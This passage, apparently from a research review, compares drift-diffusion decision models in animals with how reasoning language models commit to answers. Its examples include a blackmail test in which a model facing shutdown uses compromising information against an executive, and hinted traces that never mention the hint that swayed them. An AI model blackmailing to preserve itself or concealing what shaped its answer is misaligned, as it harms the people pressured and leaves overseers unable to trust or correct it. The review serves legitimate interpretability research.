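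The stepping model fitted 31 of the 40 neurons better. Both models reproduced the average ramp fairly well, but the stepping model was much better at predicting how the variance between trials changed over time. When Latimer and colleagues aligned the trials on the inferred steps, the activity looked flat before and after them. They noted that this flatness alone did not rule out ramps, so they relied on the formal comparison. They added that a group of neurons could ramp collectively if its members stepped at different times within the same trial.

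Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues (2016) objected to the claim that neurons step in *Comment on "Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex"*. If neurons stepped at the end of a decision, averages aligned on the animal's response would show a step, but in earlier experiments they showed a ramp. In another task, monkeys saw a sequence of shapes, each a separate piece of evidence, and the size of the neurons' response to each shape depended on the strength of that evidence. If many neurons had already made their only step, later shapes should have had less effect than earlier ones, but their effect did not decrease.

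They also considered the comparison unfair because the stepping model could place its step at any time, while the ramping model had to start its ramp at a fixed time. The monkey probably used only 70 to 300 milliseconds of evidence in trials that lasted at least 500, so a short ramp could begin at different times and look like a step. The analysis by Latimer and colleagues had even favored the stepping model for some simulated ramps. Gradual commitment in a reasoning trace could also look like a step if the model restates the question at varying length and then builds up a preference within a few sentences.

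In *Response to Comment on "single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex"* (2016), the original team replied that these objections did not affect its finding that steps described most of the neurons' activity statistically better than ramps did. A later comparison, *Discrete Stepping and Nonlinear Ramping Dynamics Underlie Spiking Responses of LIP Neurons* (2019), attributes the activity to both steps and ramps, and the ramps can be curved.

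*Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision* (Steinemann, Stine and colleagues, 2024) provided better evidence by recording up to 203 neurons simultaneously in the same brain area and combining their activity into a single signal. On individual trials, this signal wandered instead of jumping. Its variance grew over time, and its early and late values were correlated about as strongly as diffusion predicts, after an adjustment for variance from other sources. One method of combining the activity used weights fitted to ramps, which could have favoured a gradual result, but two methods that didn't assume ramps gave similar signals. Talluri and Nienborg's commentary, *Tracking the evolution of a single choice* (2024), describes the result as further evidence for drift-diffusion.

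In *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions*, Luo, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that rats' decisions had both a gradual and an abrupt part. The rats heard clicks from the left and right and had to turn towards the side with more clicks. The researchers recorded hundreds of neurons in the frontal cortex and the striatum, a structure deeper in the brain, and estimated how their joint activity changed. At first, the clicks drove most of the change. Then the activity rapidly turned in a different direction and changed largely independently of the clicks.

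Luo and colleagues proposed that this transition marks commitment, and used a simpler model to estimate when it occurred in each trial. The timing varied widely and was not tied to the start of the sounds or to the response. As they had predicted, clicks influenced the rat's choice before the transition but had little effect after it. The same model could reproduce both gradual ramps and abrupt steps in neurons' activity, so both can occur during a single decision.

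The single-neuron fits left the question open, but the population recordings favour gradual accumulation before the choice. They do not rule out steps in individual neurons, and the abrupt transition was found in a different species, task and set of brain areas. In a study of the monkey area, *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations*, So, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2026) trained monkeys to signal first that they had decided and only later what they had decided. Forced answers from a reasoning model show which answer is ahead, but don't separately show whether the model has finished deciding.

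The experiments on animals suggest better tests for reasoning models. Researchers could insert equally strong pieces of evidence at different points in a trace and let the model continue to its final answer, as in the task with shapes. In an accumulator without leak or suppression, each piece should shift the log-odds by about the same amount until the preference reaches a bound, and later pieces should have little effect. If one sentence settles the answer, even strong evidence before it should hardly move the preference.

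## Whether reasoning models weigh evidence and spend time as accumulators do

An accumulator without leak or suppression weights all evidence equally until it reaches its bound, and reaches it sooner when the evidence is stronger. Researchers can look for both properties in a model's answers and trace lengths, without reading its activations. Reasoning models weigh evidence fairly evenly, but apparently because they go back over it in writing. The length of their traces is a poor measure of decision time.

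### The weight of each letter

Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, showed seven models a series of letters, one per conversation turn, and asked which of two target letters had appeared more often. A model can solve the task perfectly by keeping a running total, adding 1 for one target and subtracting 1 for the other, and answering according to the sign of the total. Every target letter should therefore have the same weight, wherever it appears. The standard sequence had 40 letters, 22 of one target and 18 of the other. The researchers entered the reply "WAIT" for the model after every letter except the last, so each model saw the whole sequence. They then continued each conversation in two ways, with the model either answering at once or reasoning first.

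To find out how much each letter counted, they fitted a regression to 200 sequences per model and condition:

y = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_T x_T + error

Here y is the log-odds that the final answer is one target rather than the other, and xᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on which target appeared at position i. The constant b is a preference that doesn't depend on the letters, and wᵢ is the integration weight of position i.

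When the models answered immediately, the last few letters had by far the most weight, and the first had slightly more than those in the middle, which had almost none. In five of the seven conditions, the probabilities the models gave the right letter scored worse on average than a 50–50 guess. After the models reasoned, the scores improved and the letters had nearly equal weight.

A leaky accumulator would also favour the last letters, but the weights can't show that a leak is responsible. For example, weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for three letters could come from a total that halves before each new letter is added, or from one that never fades but counts each letter twice as strongly as the one before. There may also be no running total, if the answer depends mostly on the last letters. Xue and colleagues therefore treat the weights as a description of behaviour and do not estimate a leak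 from them.

An absorbing bound would have the opposite effect and reduce the weight of later letters, because letters that arrive after the bound is reached can't change the choice. After reasoning, the models weighted the letters nearly equally, so there is no sign that they stopped partway through the list.

### Recounting from the text

Both answers continued from the same conversation, so the weights evened out after the last letter. In the traces Xue and colleagues present, the models went through the letters in order, wrote down counts and sometimes checked them. At the final answer, the models directed part of their attention to these counts. Their attention to the original letters stayed concentrated on the first and last ones, with or without reasoning, so the equal weights did not come from a final step that read all the letters evenly.

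The length of the reasoning also looks more like counting than accumulation to a bound. It grew markedly with the number of letters in every model, but fell only weakly as one target became more dominant. Xue and colleagues increased the imbalance between the letters fourfold, from 5% to 20%. In the drift-diffusion model with bounds at 0 and 4, raising the drift by the same factor, from 0.25 to 1, cuts the mean time from 3.7 units to 1.9. With bounds at 0 and 2, the time falls only from 0.98 to 0.76, so a weak effect does not rule out an accumulator. The growth with the number of letters is harder to explain, because a process that stops at a bound should not take longer when more letters remain, unless the bound is so distant that the letters usually run out first.

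Xue and colleagues limit their conclusion in several ways. They did not check whether the models' activations already contained a running count before the reasoning began, so the reasoning may only have made an existing count usable. Transformers can keep such counts. Other researchers found that one production model tracks the number of characters in a line to predict where the line will break. Xue and colleagues chose their traces as illustrations, although most of the others they inspected looked similar. Attention alone does not show what caused an answer. For some models, the sampling settings also differed between the two kinds of answer. None of the seven models used more than 12 billion parameters per token, so the largest models may behave differently.

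If the models do recount, the evidence that matters to an accumulator is the text they write while reasoning, not the order of the material in the prompt. A starting point is harder to measure because a forced answer before the first token of reasoning is a direct answer, and direct answers gave the most weight to whatever came last. If a user's opinion comes at the end of the prompt, part of the apparent shift in the starting point may be due to the opinion's position. Moving the opinion to the beginning in half the prompts would show how much.

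In a second experiment, the models answered without reasoning but could stop before seeing all 20 letters, as a person can in an ordinary decision task. They stopped early in only about 12% of games. Over ten games with feedback, their answers became more confident and less accurate, and they gave the last letter even more weight. So the models' confidence does not always match the evidence they have accumulated.

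### Memory, bias and decisiveness

In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) fitted the same model of evidence integration to people and language models. In their game, one of four buttons shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons unavailable in each round, and then identifies the biased button. Forty-six people played 100 games each and were right about 61% of the time, compared with 68% for the best possible strategy.

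In the fitted model, each observation changes a memory score for each button. The parameter β controls how the weight of an observation depends on when it came. At zero, all rounds count equally. If β is positive, old observations fade, and if it is negative, early ones dominate. At the end, the probability of choosing button k is proportional to

ωₖ · exp(κhₖ)

where hₖ is the memory score, κ is how sharply the choice follows memory, and ωₖ is a constant preference for that button. Two further parameters describe the choice of which button to press. The sampling gain m is how strongly that choice follows the evidence, and the inertia γ is the tendency to repeat the previous press.

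| Player | Memory β | Sharpness κ | Sampling gain m | Inertia γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | −2.34 | 0.25 | 2.04 | 0.55 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | −0.05 | 1.60 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, low effort | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 1.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, high effort | −0.06 | 1.74 | 0.62 | 0.09 |
| People | 0.08 | 1.71 | 1.74 | 0.06 |
| Best strategy | 0.00 | 10.51 | 3.76 | 0.65 |

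With little reasoning, GPT-OSS-20B gave the second observation about a tenth of the weight of the first, but with more reasoning even the fifteenth had about half the weight of the first. Its choices also became much sharper. If the evidence in memory favours one button over another by log-odds of 2, the odds of choosing it are 1.6 to 1 at low effort and 25 to 1 at high effort. Across the eight models that Guiomar and colleagues tested both ways, reasoning usually moved β towards zero, raised κ and lowered inertia, which brought the models closer to people. They caution that β is hard to estimate for players who choose almost at random.

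The constant preferences did not reliably disappear. In GPT-OSS-20B, the preference for button A over button D at the final choice was 0.75 in log-odds at low effort and 0.90 at high effort. It mattered less at high effort only because the evidence had more weight. Such a preference acts like a shifted starting point, which reasoning can outweigh without removing.

Two traces from the same game illustrate what the parameters may reflect. At low effort, GPT-OSS-20B noted that C had come up red twice and answered C. At high effort, it listed all fifteen rounds, found that A had been red three times out of four and C five times out of seven, chose A, which was correct, and then repeated the count. But comparing fractions differs from adding up evidence. A button that was red once in one press has a higher fraction than one that was red nine times in ten, yet the first result raises the odds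 that the button is biased only 1.8-fold, and the second about 40-fold. A β near zero means that the rounds count about equally, but doesn't show that the model accumulates log-likelihood ratios.

The fit also has no bound, because the experimenters set the number of rounds. As with any fit to choices alone, a higher κ could reflect better use of the evidence or greater caution. Token counts don't help much to tell these apart either. At high effort, GPT-OSS-20B wrote about 8,000 to 12,000 tokens before each press and 2,000 to 5,000 before the final choice. Yet across the eight models, reasoning reduced the accuracy lost through poor final choices by 10.9 percentage points and the accuracy lost through poor sampling by only 3.0.

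### Trace length and human response times

An accumulation model of human decisions has to fit response times as well as choices. For a reasoning model, the obvious counterpart to response time is the length of its trace. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) cites a 2025 study by de Varda and colleagues in which the length of DeepSeek-R1's traces had an average correlation of 0.57 with human response times within a task. Across tasks, the correlation was 0.97, but this figure compares only seven task averages.

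Such correlations don't require an accumulator. Adding three numbers takes more written steps than adding two, and it takes people longer. When Hu and Wang compared easier and harder arithmetic problems, such as those without and with carrying, the harder ones had longer traces in 47 of 48 comparisons. Any method that works through a sum step by step would probably produce the same pattern. The link may also be fragile. *Performative Thinking?* (2025) reports that it vanished on problems with a different structure, and suggests that length may largely reflect approximate recall of the training data. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), which compares human response times with model effort on content-moderation decisions, itself warns that correlations do not establish any connection between the underlying algorithms.

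A better test would change the model's caution and see whether length and accuracy change together. Ratcliff and McKoon did this with students by asking them to answer either quickly or accurately. The closest equivalent for GPT-OSS models is a setting for low, medium or high reasoning effort. In Hu and Wang's experiments, this setting hardly changed the length of traces on arithmetic and had modest effects on their other tasks. The correlation with human times was about the same at every level. They interpret the setting as a ceiling on length and conclude that training fixes how the models distribute their effort over problems.

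However, Hu and Wang point out that an unchanged correlation is uninformative if the setting did not change the length. Their statistical tests for an effect were also inconclusive. The setting clearly can matter, since GPT-OSS-20B behaved very differently at low and high effort in the button game. Hu and Wang's problems may have been too easy for the models to need more reasoning. A ceiling would also cut off only the longest traces, while a wider bound would lengthen nearly all of them.

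### Longer traces and wrong answers

Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, used the data from de Varda and colleagues to ask whether longer attempts at the same problem are more successful. The main comparison used 400 visual puzzles. Puzzles that took people longer also tended to have longer model traces, but the correlations were only 0.16 to 0.30 across five reasoning models. Among attempts at the same puzzle, successful human attempts lasted about 27% longer than failed ones, whereas successful model traces were about 21% shorter than failed ones.

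The estimates for a set of intuitive-reasoning questions were in the same direction. On a third task, about relations between objects, successful attempts were longer for both people and models when Wang analysed them separately. But each model made only five to eight errors on that task, so this exception is weak evidence.

A drift-diffusion model could fit the reasoning models' slower errors if the drift varied between attempts or the bounds moved closer together over time. Varying the starting point could fit the human pattern too, but is probably the wrong explanation. Some people made only a few changes to the puzzle before they failed, which suggests that they gave up. A model with one bound per answer can't represent giving up, which is different from gathering enough evidence for a wrong answer.

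The data also contain only one trace per model and puzzle. The 21% therefore comes from comparing different models on the same puzzle, and does not show that one model's own longer traces fail more often. Wang proposes running the same model on the same problem many times with randomly assigned token budgets, and making it answer when the budget runs out. If accuracy rises with the budget, the extra reasoning is useful even though many of the longest traces end wrong. A trace's content may matter more than its length. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) found that across ten models, the share of failed steps in a trace predicted correctness better than length did.

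### Unrelated text and early stopping

The strongest evidence against using total length comes from an experiment in which the problems stayed the same. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, gave models problems either alone or with irrelevant material, such as long extracts from Shakespeare's plays. The material shortened the reasoning by up to 74%. To see where the tokens had gone, they located the first candidate answer in traces on MATH-500. Subtracting its position from the total gives the last column:

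| Model and prompt | Total tokens | First candidate answer | Tokens after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, problem alone | 3,421 | 797 | 2,624 |
| Qwen3-32B, with Shakespeare | 2,375 | 698 | 1,677 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, problem alone | 4,689 | 574 | 4,115 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, with Shakespeare | 2,545 | 516 | 2,029 |
| Gemma 4 31B, problem alone | 1,929 | 656 | 1,273 |
| Gemma 4 31B, with Shakespeare | 1,227 | 638 | 589 |

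The first candidate came 3–12% sooner, while the text after it shrank by 36–54%. In five of the six rows, most of the trace comes after the first candidate, so total length largely measures how long the model keeps checking. The checking is sometimes useful. On a set of olympiad problems, Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy fell from 74.5% to 67.8% with the added text.

Rodionov and colleagues then took nearly finished traces, removed the last 64 tokens and let the model write that part again under different prompts. When the prompt contained only the problem, 21% of the traces ended within those 64 tokens, compared with 46% when it also contained 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare. Because the reasoning up to that point was identical, the decision to stop depends on something besides the reasoning so far. The irrelevant text could lower the bound or make the same reasoning count as stronger evidence. The second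 explanation has some support, because the models also rated their confidence in identical traces higher when the irrelevant text was present.

This is a serious confound for experiments on social pressure. A user's opinion adds text to the prompt, and Duszenko and colleagues added more by building up their users' personal stakes over several turns. On GPQA Diamond, a single unrelated exchange before the question cut Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning from 12,364 tokens to 4,722. A researcher who found shorter traces might conclude that social pressure had lowered the bound, when any conversation would have had the same effect. The control condition needs a neutral conversation of the same length.

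### Which clock to use

Total length should not be used as the decision time in a fit. It includes all the text written after commitment, and irrelevant context changes that part most. It is still worth recording as a separate outcome, because a user's opinion might reduce the checking after commitment without changing when the model commits.

Expressing commitment as a percentage of the trace doesn't solve the problem, because the percentage also depends on the trace's total length. In the table, Gemma's first candidate answer came slightly earlier in tokens when the Shakespeare was added, but moved from 34% of the trace to 52%, so a plot of relative position would make the model look slower to reach an answer. Length also affects measurements of activations. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) found that longer generations mechanically change statistics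 of the path that activations take, so comparisons between easy and hard problems can mislead unless they correct for length.

The number of tokens from the start of reasoning to commitment is the best measure for the main fit. It excludes the final checking, and readouts can track the model's preference on the same scale. Commitment has to be measured with a readout such as forced answers, using the same rule and the same spacing of cuts in every condition. The first candidate answer in the text is not a substitute, because the model may already have settled on it or may still abandon it. Xue and colleagues make the same point about the first preference stated in their traces. Comparisons should also stay within one question and one model, because longer material takes more tokens to restate and different models divide text into tokens differently.

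It is useful to measure time in sentences as well as tokens, because a sentence often contains one step of an argument while a single token rarely does. The choice of unit can change the estimated drift. Suppose each sentence raises the log-odds by 0.5, but a user's remark makes the model write sentences of 25 tokens instead of 20. The drift per token falls by 20%, although each sentence is as effective as before. If a model instead repeats itself in short sentences that add nothing, the drift per sentence can fall more than the drift per token. If social pressure changes the drift per token but not the drift per sentence, the remark has probably changed how wordy the model is rather than how it weighs the evidence.

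## Rival explanations: an answer fixed in advance, or a few decisive sentences

Interpretability researchers have proposed two accounts of reasoning traces that don't involve evidence accumulation. In the fixed-answer account, the model settles on an answer before the first token of reasoning and then writes a justification for it, so there would be no accumulation to model. In the decisive-sentence account, a few sentences or even single tokens determine the outcome, and the rest of the trace makes little difference. A drift could then describe the average of many traces but would describe any one of them poorly.

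### An answer that comes before the reasoning

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for the answer in the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They gave five small models, none of them trained as reasoning models, four kinds of yes-or-no question. To build a probe, they averaged the activations for questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted:

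w = μ(yes) − μ(no)

The more closely a new question's activations point in the direction w, the higher its score. Cox and colleagues report the AUC, which is the chance that a question the model will answer "yes" scores higher than one it will answer "no". Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Type of question | AUC, five models | Gemma 2 9B accuracy without reasoning | Gemma 2 9B accuracy with reasoning |
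|---|---|---|---|
| Does the sentence contain an anachronism? | 0.99–1.00 | 87.4% | 87.8% |
| Is the action socially acceptable? | 0.99–1.00 | 89.8% | 88.6% |
| Is the sentence about sport plausible? | 0.81–0.96 | 77.8% | 89.0% |
| Does the statement follow from the premises? | 0.69–0.88 | 65.4% | 89.6% |

The probes were weakest on logical deduction, where reasoning helped most. This suggests that models compute those answers at least partly in the trace.

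A probe can reach an AUC near 1 even if the model hasn't stored a decision. In one question, a soldier on Iwo Jima speaks into an iPhone, and a probe may detect the clash of dates before the model has turned it into an answer. Cox and colleagues accept this reading and think the probes detect general concepts such as "impossible", which determine the answer in context.

To test whether the direction affects the answer, they added a multiple of w to the activations at every token the model wrote. This changed more answers than equally large additions in random directions at right angles to w. In some steered traces, the model invented premises. In one, it stated that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and then accepted a sentence about Messi that it had correctly rejected before. In others, it gave correct premises but drew the opposite conclusion.

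The simplest accumulator does not predict invented premises, because the preference in that model does not change the evidence. However, the steered traces were often incoherent. A language model sorted 200 of them, all with wrong answers, and judged that 108 combined false premises with a conclusion that didn't follow. Only 47 argued coherently from false premises. The steering also acted on the answer tokens, so it may have changed some answers directly, as Cox and colleagues acknowledge. And steering at every token resembles a biased drift more than a shifted starting point, so the experiment doesn't show that a preference present only at the start would have the same effect.

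The evidence from reasoning models is mixed. Cox and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-OSS-20B. The probe's AUC exceeded 0.9 for anachronisms but was considerably lower for the other questions, and steering changed hardly more answers than random pushes did, even for anachronisms. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models rely more on what they write. In *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), by contrast, steering changed the decisions of two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. These models were deciding whether to call an external tool, and a model can perhaps often decide that from the request alone.

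Li and colleagues looked for early answers inside longer traces. At each reasoning step, they checked whether the logit lens gave the correct answer a probability above 30%, and whether that answer had already appeared in the text. The two checks agreed at 61.9% of steps on average. They then sorted about 168,000 mismatches into overlapping categories. In 58.0% of the mismatches, the lens reading hardly changed during the step. They interpret these steps as text written after the model had committed.

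Further tests suggest that many of these steps contribute little. Replacing their text lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, less than replacing neighbouring or random steps. Cutting the trace at one of these steps gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it at a random step, though possibly only because these steps tend to come later in the trace. When Li and colleagues removed the answer's direction from the activations, many answers changed on some tasks, so the lens does detect something that affects the answer.

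But the 58.0% doesn't measure how often the answer came first, because a step also counts as a mismatch if the text has already stated the answer and the lens reading is low. That could easily happen when the next word is not the answer. Readings that settle on the answer at least two steps before the text states it are a separate category, which made up only 1.4% of the total.

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, turn the fixed-answer account into a formal model called hypothesis lock-in. The language model first draws a hypothesis h₀ at random, given the question q. It then writes each reasoning token R given both the question and the hypothesis:

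h₀ ~ p(· | q)

Rₜ ~ p(· | q, h₀, R₁, …, Rₜ₋₁)

Since every token depends on h₀, tokens that support it are more likely than tokens that contradict it. More reasoning raises the model's confidence but cannot change whether h₀ was right. Hiremath and Hiremath suggest that in practice the first few tokens of the trace act as h₀. If so, continuations sampled from the prompt alone should often reach different answers, while continuations sampled from a sentence or two into a trace should nearly all reach the same one.

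Hiremath and Hiremath's own evidence for lock-in is weak. They gave 47 trick questions to Llama-3.1-8B with reasoning budgets of up to about 2,048 tokens, and some wrong answers persisted when the model was allowed to reason briefly. If lock-in occurs, stated confidence should move further from accuracy as reasoning gets longer. But the calibration error, which measures that gap, fell from 0.104 with a light budget to 0.015 with a heavy one. They also report that confidence exceeded accuracy by more than 0.25 at every budget. By their own definitions, the calibration error can't be smaller than that excess, so the two sets of figures can't describe the same responses. They acknowledge that real models can revise a hypothesis partway through.

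### Tokens where the path divides

Research on decisive tokens began with older models. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, studied GPT-3.5, which had no reasoning training but could write out short solutions step by step. At each token of a response, they took every alternative to which the model gave at least a 5% chance and sampled 30 continuations from it. They then calculated

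oₜ = Σ p(w | text before t) · oₜ,w

where the sum runs over the possible tokens w, and oₜ,w is the distribution of final answers if the model writes w. The result, oₜ, is the forecast just before the software picks the token. The forecast then moves to oₜ,w for the chosen token, so it changes a lot only if the alternatives lead to different answers. Bigelow and colleagues call such a token a forking token.

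In one response, GPT-3.5 had to identify an American actress born on 19 June 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was forecast as the most likely final answer until the 34th token, where the model wrote "Mia". Almost all continuations from that point ended with Mia Sara. A statistical test for abrupt changes found at least one in 27–43% of responses to mathematics and general-knowledge questions, in 63% on a letter puzzle and in none on a coin-flip task, with about 30 questions per task.

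Some of these forks occurred at the answer itself. In one physics question, when GPT-3.5 was about to state an acceleration, it gave the digit 9 a 54% chance and the digit 8 a 29% chance. The forecast stayed uncertain until the model wrote the 9. A random draw at the end determined the outcome, so this case fits neither an answer fixed in advance nor an accumulator that reaches its bound during the reasoning.

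Forks can also occur at words that seem unimportant. In *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026), a small Llama model worked on a word problem about a birthday. When it wrote a comma after "There are 4 friends", its solution left out the birthday host. When it wrote "invited" instead, its solution included the host and reached the right answer. The paper offers three such cases as illustrations and doesn't estimate how common they are.

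### Measuring the importance of a sentence

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) extended the method to whole sentences in a reasoning model, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. They chose ten competition mathematics problems that the model solved 25–75% of the time and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The traces averaged 144 sentences.

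To measure the importance of a sentence S, they cut the trace just before it and sampled 100 continuations, each of which begins with some replacement sentence T. They discarded continuations in which T meant much the same as S. Another 100 continuations started just after S. The importance of S is the difference between the two distributions of final answers:

importance(S) = Σ p′(a) · log( p′(a) / p(a) )

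where the sum runs over the possible answers a, p′(a) is the share of continuations ending in a when a different sentence replaces S, and p(a) is the share when S stays. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the sentence makes no difference.

Suppose that 40% of continuations of the train question end in 16:15 without a certain sentence and 90% with it, and that all others end in 16:05. The importance of the sentence is then

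0.4 · log(0.4/0.9) + 0.6 · log(0.6/0.1) = 0.75

A sentence that raises the share from 40% to 45% has an importance of only 0.005. It raises the log-odds by 0.2, compared with 2.6 in the first case. Thirteen such small rises would have the same total effect as the one large rise, but the importances of the 13 sentences would add up to only about 0.05. Sampling error alone produces an average importance of about 0.01 when there are two possible answers and 100 continuations on each side. The measure therefore detects decisive sentences easily but can miss a preference that builds up gradually.

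Sentences that set out a plan or return to an earlier step had the highest average importance, well above that of sentences that recall facts or calculate. The researchers call sentences with unusually high importance thought anchors. Duszenko and colleagues' sycophantic anchors are based on this idea.

In one trace, the model was asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 needs only three bits. The share of continuations that reached the right answer fell from sentence 6 to sentence 12. In sentence 13, the model decided to convert the number to decimal first, and the share rose sharply.

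Forced answers missed this change, and over all the traces they ranked calculations as most important. This makes sense because a plan changes which calculation comes next without indicating whether the answer is 19 or 20. In an accumulator, such a sentence would change the drift from that point on but not the evidence already accumulated. A fit with one drift per question cannot represent this. Because they change the drift, the decisive sentences of Bogdan and colleagues also differ from the single jump in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, which was found using forced answers.

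Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, point out that removing a sentence once may not remove its content, because the model often writes the same thing later. They therefore kept resampling until the content no longer reappeared. In their test scenario, a model about to be shut down is given compromising information about the executive responsible. Statements that the model's own survival came first usually disappeared after one to four resamplings, and removing them had almost no effect on whether the model resorted to blackmail. Removing sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had a larger effect. A sentence that stands out to a human reader may thus have little influence on the decision.

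The activations also contain some information about where a response could turn towards a different answer. Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, gave Llama-3.2 3B a question about profit and loss. At the 114th token, the model wrote "loss", and the forecast moved from the correct "3% profit" to "3% loss". Steering the activations towards the correct answer often worked before that token, but almost never after it. Across the tokens of this response, steering success correlated at 0.57 with the forecast for the correct answer, both on logarithmic scales.

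Steering's sudden loss of control over the answer could mean that the decision had become irreversible, but an accumulator without a bound would show the same loss. Adding 2 to the log-odds raises a probability of 50% to 88%, but it raises a probability of 0.25% to only 1.8%. Steering may have shifted the log-odds just as much after the fork and still failed to change the answer.

Zur and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict the forecast from the activations at a single token. The probes' average error, again a Kullback–Leibler divergence, was 0.11 with Llama's own activations and 0.19 with activations from a different model that read the same text. Most of the information was therefore available from the text, but Llama's activations added some. The sample was only ten questions, and the training and test tokens came from the same responses, which makes prediction easier.

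### Many slight nudges

In another experiment, Macar and colleagues found that a hint can change an answer without any decisive sentence. They gave the same 14-billion-parameter reasoning model questions from MMLU, some with a remark that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They chose 40 traces that ended in that wrong answer but never mentioned the professor, all from questions where the remark made the answer at least 10 percentage points more common.

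They then copied the beginning of each trace into a prompt without the professor's hint and sampled 100 continuations. They repeated this after every sentence to measure how much of the hint's effect came from the text up to that point alone. The share of continuations ending in the professor's answer increased over the trace, usually gradually and without a spike at any one sentence. Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning. The hint slightly biases many choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to go back and check, and the model without the hint does not immediately reject the result. They contrast this with making up reasons for an answer fixed in advance.

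Nudged reasoning is close to a biased drift, but the selection of traces weakens the evidence. All 40 traces ended in the professor's answer, and sorting traces by their final answer produces a rise even without a hint. Comparing them with unhinted traces that reach the same wrong answer would show how much of the gradual shape is due to the hint. Across all the traces, the word "Wait" was 30% less common when the prompt contained a hint, a finding that does not depend on this selection. The hint could have biased the reasoning, or the model could have needed less checking before it answered.

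The same paper reports a similar pattern in decisions about job applicants. Qwen3-8B read identical résumés under names typical of Black women or White men and decided whether to offer an interview. On average, the kinds of sentences in the trace accounted for 77.5% of the name's effect on the decision, but the statistical test was significant for only five of eight résumés. The analysis was a regression, so it doesn't prove the sentences caused the difference.

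### Where the accounts conflict

An accumulator model can mimic both rival explanations. An answer fixed in advance corresponds to a starting point at or very near one bound, and a decisive sentence corresponds to an unusually large increment. The drift-diffusion model's normally distributed noise makes such increments very rare, but other noise distributions allow them.

A starting point near a bound still leads to different predictions from a fixed answer. In the earlier example with bounds at 0 and 4 and a drift of 0.5 towards 16:15, suppose x starts at 0.2, close to the bound for 16:05. The accumulator reaches that bound in 82% of runs, after an average of 0.35 time units. In the other 18%, it reaches the bound for 16:15, after an average of 4.3 units. If the model had fixed its answer in advance, reasoning could not change it, and these long, corrected traces would not occur.

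| Test | Answer fixed in advance | A few decisive sentences | Accumulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh continuations from the prompt | nearly all agree | often disagree | disagree unless the starting point or drift is extreme |
| Fresh continuations from later points | agree as much as before | agreement rises at a few sentences | agreement rises over many sentences |
| Altering part of the reasoning | answer stays the same | answer changes if a decisive sentence is affected | answer changes more often as more evidence is lost |

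The simplest test of whether the answer is fixed in advance is to sample many traces from the same prompt. The activations at the prompt's last token are the same in every trace, so if 60% of the traces end in "yes" and 40% in "no", no probe at that token can predict which answer a given trace will reach. Sampling during the trace must have decided the answer. A probe can reach a high AUC across different questions without predicting any of this variation within a question.

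Much of the disagreement between the accounts probably comes from the choice of questions. Bogdan and colleagues required a success rate between 25% and 75%, which excludes questions the model always answers the same way. Cox and colleagues obtained their clearest results on questions where reasoning hardly improved accuracy. Boppana and colleagues found that the same model reached an answer early on an easy recall question and changed its answer late on a harder one. Researchers fitting an accumulation model should therefore let the starting point vary between questions and check it against fresh continuations from the prompt.

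Experiments that alter the reasoning are evidence against a strictly fixed answer. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, no more than 20% of the answers changed in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, so the models usually didn't need the text. But when they replaced it with similar reasoning that implied the opposite answer, 52–78% of the answers changed on the anachronism questions, where the probes had been almost perfect. The models had an answer available in advance but often switched when the text contradicted it, as an accumulator would if it started near one bound and then received strong evidence for the other answer.

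Models also differ in how much their answers depend on the written reasoning. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) put an error into one step of a correct solution, removed all later steps and measured the correct answer's lead over its closest rival. On logic problems, the lead shrank by 84% in Llama-3.1-8B and by 21% in a DeepSeek model, but grew by 52.5% in Gemma-2-9B, which solved 99% of the problems. Gemma apparently did not need its written reasoning for these problems. On arithmetic, the lead shrank by more than 96% in both Llama and the DeepSeek model. Because the later steps were also removed, these figures combine the effects of the error and the missing text.

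To distinguish a starting point from the rival explanations, researchers should steer the activations only before the reasoning begins and then let the model continue undisturbed. They also need to steer in the right direction. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) reports that the features encoding a reasoning model's future behaviour differ from those that earlier work typically used for steering. A failure to steer, as with GPT-OSS-20B, may therefore mean only that the researchers steered in the wrong direction.

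Tests of individual sentences should insert text that the model could have written at that point. In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences of doubt or ethical concern and sentences from other traces hardly changed the outcome. Sentences with the same meaning had much larger effects when the model itself produced them during resampling, and some eliminated blackmail entirely. Inserting equally strong evidence at different points, as in the monkey experiment with shapes, could therefore make a model look committed when it is only ignoring text that doesn't fit.

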